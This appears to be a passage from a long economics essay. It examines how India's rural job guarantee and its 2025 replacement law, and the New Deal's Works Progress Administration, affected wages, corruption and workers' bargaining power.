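Some critics doubted that the programme could have affected private wages, because it supplied such a small share of rural work. The 2017 working paper argues that the programme's availability was what mattered. About half of rural households in Andhra Pradesh had registered, and 32% took part at some point in 2011–12. A landowner bargaining with a worker would have had to assume that the worker could get a public job, even if most workers didn't take one in a given month. The paper also cites research showing that a higher official programme wage did not increase what workers earned from the programme. Improving the way officials ran it did increase those earnings, and the paper estimates that this also raised private wages about as much as Imbert and Papp found that introducing the programme had.

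### From farmers' complaints to a 60-day pause

Farm employers noticed the change in wages, and their complaints reached the central government within a decade. According to the Indian news site Scroll, a 2015 task force reported that farmers faced acute labour shortages at peak seasons. Its leader, the economist Arvind Panagariya, was then vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute. He proposed letting farmers hire workers through the programme and pay perhaps 75% of their wages, with the government paying the rest. The government did not adopt the idea.

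In 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi set up a panel of seven state chief ministers to consider the programme's effect on farming costs. The panel's 2020 report found no adverse effect on farmers' incomes in the medium to long run, even though real rural wages had risen. It also found that those wages had nearly stopped rising. The panel judged that paying for labour on private farms would cost the government too much, and recommended adding more agricultural work to the list of permitted projects.

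The government replaced the 2005 act with the *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* Act (2025), in force since 1 July 2026. The new act raises the guarantee to 125 days a year but requires each state to stop all programme work for 60 days around sowing and harvest. This differs from the solution recommended by the panel that Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the minister in charge of the bill, had convened. States must announce the stoppage dates in advance and can set different ones for different districts or villages.

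According to the act's preamble, the purpose is to ensure enough farm labour in peak seasons. The government's explanatory note, the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), is more direct and lists "prevention of wage inflation" among the benefits to farmers. It argues that workers lose nothing, because the 125 days still fit into the other 305 days. Farmers do have a serious problem at harvest, since a crop can spoil while they look for workers. A small farmer who has to hire help may also be nearly as poor as the people hired.

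But fitting the days into the rest of the year does not preserve their effect on wages. Suppose a day of harvesting is worth 600 rupees to a farmer and the worker gets half the gain from a deal. The programme now pays an average of 327 rupees a day, up from 299, according to IANS's *VB-G RAM G Act kicks in nationwide with 10 pc hike* (2026). With that job to fall back on, the worker would earn about 464 rupees a day at harvest. If programme work stops and the only alternative is casual work at 200 rupees, the harvest wage falls to 400. Extra programme work in the slack season would add income but would not restore the 64 rupees a day lost at harvest. The formula probably exaggerates the size of the loss, as the Austrian evidence suggested, but the direction is hard to dispute, and preventing wage inflation was one of the government's stated aims.

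The promised 25 extra days may also add little. According to the same government note, only a small proportion of households had completed even 100 days since the pandemic. A household that worked 40 days a year because officials offered no more gains nothing from a higher limit, and it loses any days it would have worked during the pause.

Sameet Panda and Chakradhar Buddha, who study public services at the research group LibTech India, made the fullest case against the pause in The Wire. They object that the law withdraws public work just when workers could bargain hardest. They do not deny that the guarantee raised wages, and say it was meant to. They describe a Dalit woman (from a caste group long treated as untouchable) in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, who had depended on dominant-caste landowners for almost all her work and often faced abuse if she refused it. Once she could count on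 close to 100 days of public work a year, she chose which farm jobs to take, asked for more money and stopped putting up with degrading treatment. This is one person's story, told by opponents of the law, but she behaved as higher reservation wages would lead workers to behave.

Panda and Buddha add that in rain-fed regions there may be no steady farm work even at sowing and harvest. The pause lowers wages where farms compete for workers, but where they don't, it takes away income without giving farmers any labour they could use, and people may have to borrow or migrate. States could avoid some of this harm by choosing the dates village by village, though Panda and Buddha doubt that officials will be that precise. They also point out that many small farmers work their own fields in the peak weeks and take wage work the rest of the year, so a law meant to help farmers may hurt some of them.

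The dispute is useful evidence about bargaining power because the two sides largely agree that public jobs pushed up harvest wages. The government wanted to stop this, while its critics wanted it to continue. The dispute also supports part of Kalecki's prediction, since employers objected to secure public work even though taxpayers funded it, and won a restriction on it during the season when it cost them most. The 209-district wage data suggest that this was the season when the guarantee had raised farm pay.

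### The gains depended on landowners needing workers

All of these effects on private wages depended on employers wanting to hire. Landowners in Andhra Pradesh paid more because they needed labourers to tend their crops, and those labourers could now work for the programme instead. If a machine could have done the same work for less than the programme wage, many landowners would probably have bought or rented one, like the firm with the $12 machine in the previous section.

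In the experiment, the average household gained 9,600 rupees, of which only about 1,300 came from the programme. Without private employers, households would lose the other 8,200, along with the private wages they had been earning before the reform. A guarantee could replace some of that income by offering far more than 100 days of work, but it would then be the main employer, and workers could not bargain with it by threatening to work for a landowner instead.

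The seasonal pause would also lose its purpose if harvesting were automated, because farmers would no longer complain about a shortage of workers. The Press Information Bureau reports that monitors in several states found machines already in use on public works projects that were supposed to employ people.

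## India's rural job guarantee: corruption, votes and repeal

Under India's 2005 act, rural workers could press their claim to a job by complaining to a higher official, speaking at a public audit, going to court, or voting against whoever had failed them. But twenty years of evidence suggest that the act gave workers much less power over the state than over landowners.

### Odisha's missing wage rise

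On 1 May 2007 the eastern state of Odisha raised the programme's minimum daily wage from 55 rupees to 70. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013), in *The Marginal Rate of Corruption in Public Programs*, traced what happened to the extra 15 rupees. They sampled 1,938 households that official records listed as having worked for the programme between March and June 2007, then sent surveyors to ask the households what work they had done and how much they had received. Local conflict kept the surveyors out of some villages. They accounted for 1,408 households, including some that had moved away or never existed. Only 821 of the 1,408 reported ever having worked for the programme.

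Wages jumped in May in the official records, but workers reported no increase. Officials had claimed the higher wage from the government and kept the difference. Some village councils kept reporting the old rate, probably because they had not heard about the change, and these served as a comparison group. Workers there did no worse than workers in villages where officials claimed the new rate.

Officials stole even more by reporting work that was never done. If someone worked for 10 days, an official could report 20 and keep the pay for the other 10. Because the programme's budget was not fixed, the worker lost nothing and had little reason to complain. Counting both kinds of theft, the government spent about $4.08 before the wage rise, and $5.03 after it, for each dollar that reached a worker.

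The law let underpaid workers complain, and a simple model shows what an effective threat of complaint would have done. Suppose a worker is owed *W* rupees a day and receives *w*. Complaining costs the worker *c* in time and trouble, and succeeds with probability *p*. It is worth complaining if *p*(*W* − *w*) is more than *c*, so an official who wants to avoid complaints has to pay at least

*w* = *W* − *c*/*p*

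When *W* rises by 15 rupees, this minimum also rises by 15. If fear of complaints had been holding wages up, workers would have received the whole increase.

The survey suggests that officials were not afraid because workers were unlikely to complain to anyone above them. More than a third of workers had experienced problems on the job, but only 7% said they would take a problem to the higher offices that were supposed to hear complaints. Most would have gone to village leaders or local officials, who were often the people running the programme. Those who would do nothing mostly said that complaining took too much effort or wouldn't work. Workers who knew about the wage rise gained no more from it than those who didn't, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Workers did receive some of the increase in villages where a non-governmental organisation was active, which suggests that organised help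 made complaints more credible, though these villages may have differed in other ways.

Officials still paid workers something, which Niehaus and Sukhtankar attribute partly to workers' ability to take private jobs instead. Almost all the workers they surveyed said their alternative to the programme was a private job. Programme pay was higher in villages with plenty of land and few labourers, where private employers had to compete for workers. The legal wage was the same everywhere, so the difference came from workers' ability to find other work.

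The public job gave workers in Andhra Pradesh some protection from landowners, and workers in Odisha had some protection from the officials who ran the public jobs because they could take private ones instead. If machines did the farm work, a guarantee would still officially offer people a wage, but they would lose the private jobs that had limited how much of it officials could take.

Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that officials' own caution also limited theft after the same wage rise. An official who expects to steal more next year has a reason to avoid getting caught this year. In *Corruption Dynamics* (2012), they estimate that this caution reduced the wage rise's total effect on theft by roughly 64%.

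### Taking the money out of officials' hands

Governments had more success against theft than individual workers did. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) measured how the biometric Smartcards described in the last section affected the job programme in Andhra Pradesh. Households in the areas that received the cards early earned 24% more from public work, though the government spent no more on it. Leakage, the share of programme money that does not reach the workers it was meant for, was an estimated 18% in these areas and 30.7% elsewhere. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because many households had more than one job card, which made it hard to match official payments to people.

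The cards mainly made it harder to claim wages in the names of people who hadn't worked. Officials who wanted to keep claiming money had to provide more real jobs, and the share of households that had worked for the programme rose from 42% to 49%. Workers also received their pay 6 to 10 days sooner. Muralidharan and his co-authors estimate that the cards reduced theft by $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the new system cost.

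A reform in the northern state of Bihar targeted a different opportunity for theft. Previously, village councils received money in advance, spent it and asked for more. Officials at two higher levels had to approve each request, which took three months on average, and they could demand a cut before passing it on. Village heads estimated that these cuts consumed 21% to 30% of the programme's spending. Under the reform, a council instead entered the names of its workers and the wages they were owed, and automatically received the money from the state's account. Auditors could then immediately check whether those people existed and had worked.

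Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested this with the state government in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020). They randomly chose 69 of 195 sub-districts, in a study area of 33 million people, to use the new system from September 2012. Spending fell by 24%, but a separate survey of 9,670 households found no fall in work or wages. The records contained fewer invented households, and the median official's declared wealth was 14% lower than in the comparison areas. One author had helped design the reform as a senior official in Bihar, but the findings rest on several independent sets of data.

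The reform saved the government money but did little for workers, who waited longer for their pay because councils now had to enter more data first. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, most of the money officials stopped stealing went to workers.

Bihar cancelled the reform after seven months. Village officials had gone on strike for two weeks in December, and programme officials lobbied hard against the new system. They argued that lower spending and later wage payments showed it was wrecking the programme. Nobody yet had the survey results that would have countered this claim. The officials had bargaining power because the state could not run the programme without them. The six million registered workers in the study area had no comparable power, because the state saved money when they stayed at home.

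Between 2012 and 2015, districts across India gradually adopted a similar system. Banerjee and colleagues found that labour spending fell by 19% in the year a district adopted it and stayed lower for several years. In 2015 the Bihar findings helped India's rural development ministry win approval for a nationwide version, so officials had only delayed the reform.

### What social audits recovered

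The 2005 act also let workers inspect the accounts. It required social audits, in which villagers compare official records with what their neighbours say they did and received. The Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, a workers' and peasants' movement in Rajasthan, did much to develop the idea. Andhra Pradesh built the most thorough audit system.

Auditors there trained local programme workers for two days, then went door to door with them to check the attendance records. They also inspected worksites. Officials had to attend a public hearing afterwards, where someone read out each complaint and the accused official could answer it. These hearings drew large crowds. The whole process cost at most 1% of the programme's spending.

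In *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, Afridi and Iversen (2014) used reports from up to three rounds of audits in 300 village councils to test whether repeated audits reduced theft. The number of irregularities did not fall. The average sum in each wage-related complaint declined slightly, but complaints about building materials became more common. Officials appear to have moved from stealing wages, which workers notice, to padding bills and losing receipts, which are harder for villagers to check. Auditors could also have become better at finding fraud, which would hide a fall in theft. Afridi and Iversen adjusted for general trends over time, but the audits were not randomised, so some doubt remains.

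Villagers learned from taking part in the audits. In the first round, professional auditors filed 80% of the complaints about materials. By the third, villagers were filing more of these, and 60% of villagers' complaints concerned the harder kind of fraud. But they had no power to punish the people they caught. Between 2006 and 2013, audits in eight districts found 107,387 irregularities involving about 722 million rupees. Fewer than 1% of the cases led to dismissal or criminal proceedings, and the state had yet to recover 87% of the money. Most of the blame for wage fraud fell on field assistants, who were usually villagers on temporary contracts. Public shame may have deterred the assistants, but it had less effect on their superiors, who mostly lived elsewhere.

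National figures show the same weakness a decade later. Audits from April 2020 to September 2025 found about 10 billion rupees of misused money, of which the authorities recovered 1.23 billion, according to DT Next's *MGNREGS*. Many states did little auditing. DT Next's *Rs 900 cr misappropriated under MGNREGA in 5 years across India* reported that in 2024–25 Maharashtra audited 6,665 of its 28,292 village councils and recovered 2.29% of the money auditors found missing. The Wire described audit units that lacked money and trained staff. *Monitoring Social Audit and Grievance Redressal*, by India's national auditor (CAG), found that one state had never set up the vigilance cell meant to ensure that offenders were punished.

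Audits also probably missed most of the theft. The 2.3 billion rupees they found in 2024–25 equals about 0.25% of the programme's allocation for 2026–27. Electronic payments have made some kinds of theft harder since the Andhra Pradesh experiment, but leakage is unlikely to have fallen from 18% to almost nothing.

### Asking for work and waiting for wages

Many households that wanted work under the programme could not get it. Banerjee and colleagues calculate from a national survey that this was true of 77% of such households in Bihar in 2009–10, compared with 27% in Andhra Pradesh, which ran the programme better. Bihar is one of India's poorest states, so the guarantee was weakest in a place where people badly needed it.

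Researchers used an awareness campaign in Bihar to test whether people failed to get work because they didn't know their rights. The campaign made people more willing to do programme work but had no effect on how many did any. Officials faced little pressure to respond to the extra demand. The unemployment allowance was meant to put pressure on them, but they rarely paid it.

People who did get work often waited weeks for their wages. In the parts of Andhra Pradesh without Smartcards, workers were paid an average of 34 days after finishing a job, more than twice the legal limit. Complaints about late or missing wages rose from 28% of labour complaints in the first round of social audits to 48% in the third. A family with no savings may prefer even a badly paid private job to such a wait, so the delays also weakened the guarantee as an outside option.

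### Voters and parties

Because there was less work than people wanted, politicians could use jobs to reward supporters or attract new ones. Dey and Sen (2016) report in *Is Partisan Alignment Electorally Rewarding?* that village councils in West Bengal spent more in wards the council's ruling party had won than in wards its opponents held, and that this helped the party electorally. The pattern differed between the state's two main parties.

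Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2016), in *Local Funds and Political Competition*, found that in Rajasthan, by contrast, more money went to areas where the Congress party, which then led the national government, had done poorly in local elections. This is still political bias, but it suggests that the party was competing for the support of people who might vote for someone else, which gave them some bargaining power. If a party rewards loyal wards instead, it puts pressure on everyone else to support it.

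The programme's effect on national elections is less encouraging. Congress and its allies passed the act in 2005 and were re-elected in 2009, which many commentators credited partly to the programme. Laura Zimmermann's *The Dynamic Electoral Returns of a Large Antipoverty Program* (2021) compared otherwise similar districts that the programme reached at different times, and found that the government received less support where people had lived with the programme for longer. Voters may have welcomed the promise and then been disappointed by its delivery. If so, they were holding the government to account, but in a way that could encourage politicians to make new promises instead of keeping old ones.

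The programme might also have strengthened people politically by bringing them into village meetings, particularly women, who make up most of its workforce, but the evidence for this is thin. It is hard to tell from surveys of women who took the jobs whether the work led them to speak at meetings or whether women who were already active were more likely to get work. Research on women in village office is stronger, because India reserves some council headships for women by lot. Afridi, Iversen and Sharan (2017), in *Women Political Leaders, Corruption, and Learning*, found that councils reserved for women at first had more leakage from the programme. Officials could more easily manipulate new leaders without political experience, but these councils improved as their leaders gained experience. Like the villagers who learned to audit the programme, these leaders needed time to turn their formal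 power over it into real power.

### West Bengal loses its funding

In March 2022 the central government, led by Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party, stopped paying for the programme in West Bengal, which a rival party governed. It accused the state of misusing funds and ignoring its instructions. The act allowed it to stop payments in such cases, but also required it to fix the problems within a reasonable time. The stoppage lasted more than three years, during which hardly any new work was available. People who had already done the work were not paid until early 2024, when the state government covered their wages from its own budget.

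In June 2025 the Calcutta High Court ordered the central government to restart the programme from 1 August. The government could continue investigating past fraud and impose special conditions to prevent more, but it could not keep the programme closed indefinitely. The Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal in October.

The central government may have had good reason to suspect fraud, because researchers found so much of it in other states. But stopping the programme punished workers for what officials had done. The courts eventually upheld the workers' right, which they could not have done if the programme had lacked legal backing. By then, a household that wanted its full 100 days a year had lost about 300 days of work. Less than two months after the Supreme Court's decision, Parliament voted to replace the act.

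### A larger promise with a limited budget

Modi had long been hostile to the programme. In 2015 he told Parliament that he would keep it as a monument to the Congress party's failures, adding that his political sense told him not to abolish it. The programme survived for another decade, and during the pandemic it gave work to many people who had returned to their villages. Its survival under Modi is probably the best evidence that its workers had some power as voters.

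In December 2025 the government introduced the replacement law, known as VB-G RAM G, and Parliament passed it within days despite opposition protests. Its changes to funding may matter more than the 125-day promise and seasonal pause described in the last section.

Under the old act, the central government paid all the wages for unskilled work and three quarters of the cost of materials. If more people asked for work, its spending was supposed to rise. Under the new law, the central government sets an allocation for each state every year. Within that allocation, it pays 60% of wages and materials in most states, and the state pays the rest. A state that spends more than its allocation has to cover the whole excess. This partly returns India to the system that the 2005 act replaced, in which the budget determined how much work was available.

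PRS Legislative Research, which analyses legislation for Indian lawmakers, estimated that the states would have paid more than six times as much in 2025–26 if the new rules had applied, Hindustan Times reported in November 2026. The increase would be about that large if materials made up a quarter of all costs. Under the old rules, states paid a quarter of material costs, which would have been about 6% of the total, compared with 40% under the new rules.

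The change gives states a reason to discourage people from asking for work. Under the old act, a state paid none of the wages for an extra day of work. Now it pays about 113 rupees of the average daily wage of about 283 rupees within the allocation, and the full wage beyond it. The programme's early years show how much such incentives can matter. State governments set the wage while the central government paid it, and most states raised it repeatedly, as Niehaus and Sukhtankar point out.

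The government can reasonably argue that states will take more care to prevent fraud when their own money is at stake, and some may. But states can also save money by refusing people work, which is much easier than catching corrupt officials. Poorer states will feel the most pressure to do this, because they have less revenue and more people who need the work.

### The first months of the new law

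In its first month, July 2026, the new programme provided about half as much work as its predecessor had a year earlier. The table uses the official figures in Outlook India's *VB-G RAM G* (2026). A person-day is one day of work by one person.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days, millions | 153.3 | 76.7 | −50% |
| Households given work, millions | 14.2 | 6.9 | −51% |
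| Days per household | 10.8 | 11.1 | +3% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that households with work got about as many days as before. The amount of work fell almost entirely because fewer households got any. We would expect this if whole areas had no projects open, but not if officials had spread less work across the same people.

The rural development ministry disputes the July total and says the programme provided about 90 million person-days, which would still be a fall of 41%. The ministry also says it offered work to more than 98% of the households that asked for it, a figure reported in Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026). But official figures count only the requests that officials record, so they miss people who were turned away and people who didn't ask because they knew no work was available.

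The seasonal pause is an obvious possible cause, since July falls in the main sowing season and states can now close projects for it. Confusion during the change of systems may also have contributed. Outlook India also mentions the uneven monsoon and slow sowing, but poor rains seem unlikely to explain the fall, because more people normally need public work when there is less work on farms. If the weather mattered, it probably made the shortage of public jobs harder on workers.

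The decline appears to have started earlier. Hindustan Times' *Employment generation slowed under VB-G Ram G* (2026) reports figures presented to Parliament showing a sharp slowdown during what is usually the programme's busiest period. In the southern state of Kerala, the programme provided 15.5 million fewer days of work in the first five months of the financial year than in the same months of 2025, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Three of those months came before the new law took effect, so the new rules cannot account for the whole fall. States may have been winding down old projects, or the central government may have been releasing less money.

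Work picked up after July. IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026) (a crore is ten million) summarises a government factsheet showing that the programme had provided 316.9 million person-days by 24 September. Subtracting the July figure gives an average of just over 4 million people at work each day in August and September, compared with 2.5 to 3 million in July 2026 and nearly 5 million in July 2025. Demand varies from month to month, so this does not show whether the programme has fully recovered. An official statement in late October repeated the September total. In early November, Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Sets Single-Day Record Under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that Telangana had employed more than 500,000 people in a single day, so at least one state was offering more work.

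The same October statement, covered in IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026), gives official wage rates of 300 to 450 rupees a day. The average paid was 283 rupees, which is below the bottom of that range. The gap could exist without theft, because many workers are paid by the piece and earn less if they finish less, and the average may include work done at older rates. Given what happened in Odisha, though, it would be worth asking the workers whether they received their full wages.

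The budget is far too small for everyone to claim what the law promises. If all 151.7 million households with job cards worked 125 days at the average wage, wages alone would cost about 5.4 trillion rupees a year. The interim allocation for 2026–27 is 0.94 trillion. Even if the states' 40% is additional, the total would cover less than a third of the wages. Most households would never ask for all 125 days, and the old programme could not have afforded its full promise either. But the old law made the central government legally responsible for paying when demand exceeded the budget, and now the states are responsible.

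### What the voters' power protected

The government evidently thought it could not simply abolish the guarantee. It offered 25 more days of work, kept the language of a right and denied that workers would lose anything. Governments don't usually try this hard to placate people whose votes they can ignore. In that sense, the right gave rural workers some political power over the state.

That hold was strongest over the part of the programme that voters could most easily see, such as the increase from 100 days of guaranteed work to 125. Voters find it much harder to tell whether a village lacks work because of a funding formula, a seasonal pause, a late transfer or a dishonest official, and the central government can now blame the states. Much the same thing happened in Odisha in 2007, when the official wage went up but workers received nothing extra.

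Farmers had defeated the same government a few years earlier. In 2020 it passed three laws to deregulate agricultural markets. Farmers' unions camped on the main roads into Delhi for about a year, and the government repealed the laws in November 2021. Many of those farmers owned land, and their unions could keep large numbers of people fed and housed through the protest. Programme workers are poorer, scattered across hundreds of thousands of villages and often in debt. They cannot pressure the government by refusing to work, because that only lowers its costs.

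Workers may also have had reasons to accept the change. Some probably believed they would get more work, and others had already given up on a programme that paid late or offered them nothing. The government gives free grain to about 800 million people, so the guarantee was no longer the only help a poor household could expect. Workers' acceptance of the new law therefore does not prove that they were powerless to oppose it.

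The enforceable right to work was easy to repeal because it existed only in the 2005 act, which a parliamentary majority could replace at any time. India's constitution directs the state to secure a right to work, but only within its economic capacity, and courts cannot enforce that instruction directly. While the act was in force, a court could order the central government to fund work in West Bengal, but it could not require Parliament to keep the act.

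## The New Deal's work programmes: could relief workers strike?

A strike would have given India's programme workers little leverage over the government, but American relief workers tried one. In July 1939, more than 100,000 of them walked off jobs run by the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the main jobs programme of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of how people fare without ordinary jobs, notes that people debating job guarantees still often cite the New Deal.

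### A large programme that never guaranteed anyone a job

About 8.5 million people worked for the WPA between 1935 and 1943, according to the agency's *Final Report on the WPA Program* (1946). Nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages at some point. Employment peaked at 3.3 million in November 1938 (*Works Progress Administration*, archived web page). Workers built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,000 buildings. They also served school lunches, sewed clothes and taught adults to read.

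Applicants first had to prove that they were poor. According to the official account reproduced in GG Archives' *The WPA Under the Federal Works Agency*, local welfare agencies compared a family's income and savings with a minimum budget. The better agencies accepted families who fell more than 15% short, but many others demanded proof of extreme destitution. Only one member of a family, usually its head, could have a WPA job.

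People who passed the test still might not get work. Congress fixed the budget, which was never enough to employ everyone who qualified. In October 1935 the WPA stopped accepting people certified after that month, and it did not start again until the following July. It never employed more than about a third of those eligible, according to *Works Progress Administration 1935-1943*.

A WPA job also gave workers little bargaining power with private employers. Roosevelt wanted WPA wages to be larger than the dole, but "not so large as to encourage the rejection of opportunities for private employment". From 1937, workers who refused a private job at the prevailing wage lost their WPA job for as long as the private one would have lasted, up to 90 days. They could keep their WPA job if they turned down pay below the prevailing wage, but not if they held out for more. This removed much of what Kalecki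 thought employers feared from secure public work.

An earlier programme, the Civil Works Administration, came closer to a guarantee. Macdonald (1939), a Trotskyist critic of the New Deal, noted that it hired half its workers from unemployed people who were not on relief, and paid prevailing wages for a full week. It employed 4.3 million people by January 1934, according to *Politics, Relief, and Reform* (Wallis, Fishback and Kantor, 2006), but the government wound it down that spring. George Field, who submitted the WPA's final report, thought many former WPA administrators would agree that unemployed people should not have to go on relief to get a public job.

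### How craftsmen won the union rate and lost it again

The WPA paid a fixed monthly "security wage", which at first ranged from $19 for labourers in the rural Deep South to $94 for professionals in large northern cities. Everyone was supposed to work 120 to 140 hours a month for it. In 1935 some 2,000 bricklayers, carpenters and other craftsmen in New York struck against these terms, even though their monthly pay had just gone up by about half. TIME's *LABOR* explained that the longer hours put their hourly pay well below the union rate. Unions feared that private builders would then cut their rates too.

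That September the WPA gave way and let state officials shorten craftsmen's hours until their monthly wage matched the local hourly rate. Congress wrote the principle into law in 1936. A carpenter earning $85 a month where the union rate was $1.25 an hour, for example, would now have to work only 68 hours. The government gave him the same pay for less work, which was an easy concession while it cared more about supporting families than about finishing buildings.

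By 1939 the WPA had become more concerned with its building projects. Craftsmen on the same site worked different hours, which made projects hard to run, and tradesmen outside the WPA complained that its craftsmen used their free time to compete with them. Colonel Francis Harrington, who ran the WPA, asked Congress for uniform hours. The relief act of 1939 required almost everyone to work 130 hours a month, so a carpenter paid $85 a month now earned 65 cents an hour. The act also laid off most people who had worked for the WPA continuously for 18 months, and its budget would force the agency to cut about a million jobs.

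### The Workers Alliance

WPA workers and unemployed people had their own organisation, the Workers Alliance of America, founded in 1935. By 1939 it had more than 260,000 members, according to testimony in Congress, but only about a quarter of them could regularly pay the monthly dues of 35 or 50 cents. Even if every member had worked for the WPA, they would have made up less than a tenth of the WPA's workforce.

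The Alliance took individual complaints, including those of non-members, to WPA officials and lobbied for bigger budgets. WPA rules allowed workers to organise and choose representatives. *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2005) argues that the WPA resembled both public employment and public assistance, which led to a struggle over its workers' status and rights. They could ask for the union rate as employees, but as people on relief they were asking taxpayers for more help.

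Alliance members also went on strike, including 130 in Issaquah, Washington, in May 1939 over safety rules and pay. A local paper indexed in the University of Washington's *Labor Events Yearbook* reported that the whole community backed them. But the widespread belief that Communists controlled the Alliance greatly reduced its influence.

### The strike of July 1939

On 5 July, workers returned from a holiday weekend and found notices of the new hours. Building craftsmen in Minneapolis walked out without waiting for their unions, and others followed. Within two days, perhaps 18,000 people had left their jobs in Minnesota and closed every major project in the state. Herman Erickson, who wrote the fullest account of the walkout, was teaching economics for the WPA in Minneapolis at the time.

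According to the official count in *Strikes in 1939* (Crowther, 1940), about 123,000 people across the country stopped work for at least a day, only 4% to 6% of the two to three million on the WPA's rolls around that time. In New York City, a union leader quoted by Widick (1939) put the share of skilled workers on strike at 90%. But most WPA workers were unskilled and already worked 130 hours, so the new hours didn't affect them, and they had more to fear from the layoffs. In *Cleveland W.P.A. Strike Growing*, the socialist reporter Preis (1939) complained that the craft unions had made no demands for the unskilled and that the Workers Alliance had failed to support the Cleveland strike. In Minneapolis, however, the Alliance's local branch joined the strike committee.

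In earlier disputes, WPA officials had closed projects until they reached a settlement. This time they kept the projects open, announced that they would dismiss anyone absent for five days, and threatened to deny those workers relief. Many strikers returned in time, and the WPA dismissed thousands of others. Members of Congress introduced bills to restore the old rates, but Roosevelt ordered officials to enforce the act. On 14 July he told reporters, "You cannot strike against the government." No statute at the time prohibited federal employees from striking, though the WPA maintained that they had no legal right to.

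That evening in Minneapolis, police fired tear gas and guns into a crowd outside a WPA sewing project. They killed Emil Bergstrom, an elderly man on relief, and 17 other people were injured. The mayor then refused to keep policing the projects, so the WPA closed most of them. A week later the strikers accepted a settlement that let dismissed workers return if they swore they had broken no law, but the 130-hour rule remained. Elsewhere the strike "petered out", in the words of TIME's *RELIEF*, and Congress showed no sign of changing the act.

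Federal prosecutors then charged 162 people in Minneapolis and St Paul, including Erickson, with felonies. They used a clause that Congress had meant to protect relief workers from political manipulation, and argued that the strikers had intimidated other workers and so deprived them of their benefits. The judge set bail for the first 43 people arrested at an average of about $5,000, when a typical striker earned $60 a month. Fifteen of the 32 people convicted at trial went to prison, for between 30 days and eight months. The government dropped the charges against 120 others, including Erickson. Its lawyers told the court that Roosevelt thought the defendants had "learned their lesson" that they had no right to strike.

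### What the strikers could withhold

Two months before the WPA strike, Roosevelt had invited striking coal miners and their employers to the White House. About 330,000 miners had stopped work, and most employers soon accepted the union's terms. Later that year, some 600 shipping clerks almost shut down the port of San Francisco for nearly eight weeks. They did not get everything they wanted, but their employers had to negotiate. Crowther describes all three disputes. The number of strikers clearly doesn't explain the different results. Coal users and shipping companies needed the work done, whereas the government could wait for its new roads.

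The government saved money when WPA workers stayed away. It was also looking to dismiss a million people, and it had a waiting list of replacements. In the earlier bargaining model, it lost close to nothing from the strike and may have gained.

People would have missed some WPA work if it had stopped. The strikers in Minneapolis agreed to keep nurseries, hospital projects and public welfare services running, and the WPA later exempted much the same projects when it closed the rest. The strikers' decision was humane, but it gave up their most effective threat. Care workers in a modern job guarantee would face the same choice, and many would probably decide the same way.

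In Minneapolis, however, most of the dismissed workers could return to work, mainly because of the disorder in the streets and the mayor's refusal to deal with it. Organised benefit recipients in Argentina later used this kind of pressure on a larger scale. The craftsmen had succeeded in 1935 because they had strong unions in private construction and Roosevelt faced re-election the next year. Neither group's success depended on the value of its work to the WPA.

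### Relief and votes

Politicians knew that relief workers could also vote. According to a summary from the Independent Institute, the economist Gavin Wright found in 1974 that political variables statistically accounted for about 80% of the differences between states in New Deal spending per head. John Wallis replied that this might overstate the role of politics, because some conservative state governments, especially in the South, had obstructed Roosevelt's reforms.

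*Can the New Deal's Three R's Be Rehabilitated?* (Fishback, Kantor and Wallis, 2002) used finer data than earlier work, covering more than 3,000 counties programme by programme. The main relief programmes mostly followed Roosevelt's stated goals of relief, recovery and reform, but the prospect of electoral advantage affected where every programme's money went. This gave relief workers some influence, especially where their votes could change a result.

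Roosevelt also had electoral reasons to prevent corruption in relief programmes. Wallis and colleagues argue that he won votes from grateful families whoever ran the local relief office, while a corrupt mayor's schemes could only embarrass him. When the federal government gained more control over relief money in 1935, it therefore used it to limit manipulation by state and local politicians.

The Roosevelt administration was less careful about political manipulation that helped its own side. In 1938 the journalist Thomas Stokes reported that WPA officials in Kentucky were pressing workers to support Senator Alben Barkley, an ally of Roosevelt, in a Democratic primary. A Senate committee found abuses there and in other states. Congress responded with the Hatch Act, which Roosevelt signed on 2 August 1939, less than two weeks after the Minneapolis projects reopened. The act made it a crime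 to promise or deny relief jobs to gain political support, and barred most federal employees from campaigning. The 1939 relief act had already made it an offence to threaten someone's WPA job over their politics.

These laws protected workers from officials who wanted to control their votes, but could not make those votes decisive. In early 1939, when about three million people were working for the WPA, the House voted by 226 to 137 to cut Roosevelt's request for relief money from $875 million to $726 million. Macdonald says it was the first time the House had refused him the full amount. In *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America*, Montgomery (1994) attributes the cuts partly to the many seats conservatives had won in 1938. He also argues that workers had far less say over relief than over industrial policy, where factory strikes had brought union leaders into government.

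### Effects on private wages

The craft unions had feared that lower hourly pay on the WPA would reduce private wage rates. In its final report, the WPA said this did not happen, but it was defending its own policy and gave no figures.

Relief jobs may still have affected private employers by giving people an alternative. Todd Neumann, Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found in 2010 that private earnings rose and private employment fell after work relief expanded in American cities in the 1930s. This fits employers' complaints that relief made it harder to hire, and it resembles what Imbert and Papp found in India. If relief jobs did have this effect, the WPA gave some workers more bargaining power with private employers, even though its designers had tried to prevent this and its own workers had little power over the WPA.

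### Longer lives, with little say

The Civilian Conservation Corps offers the best evidence of what New Deal jobs did for the people who held them. Between 1933 and 1942 it sent about three million poor, unmarried young men to rural camps, where they planted forests and built parks under army supervision. They earned $30 a month, of which $25 went straight to their families, and received food, housing and medical care. They could not choose their camp, and the government could end their contracts at any time.

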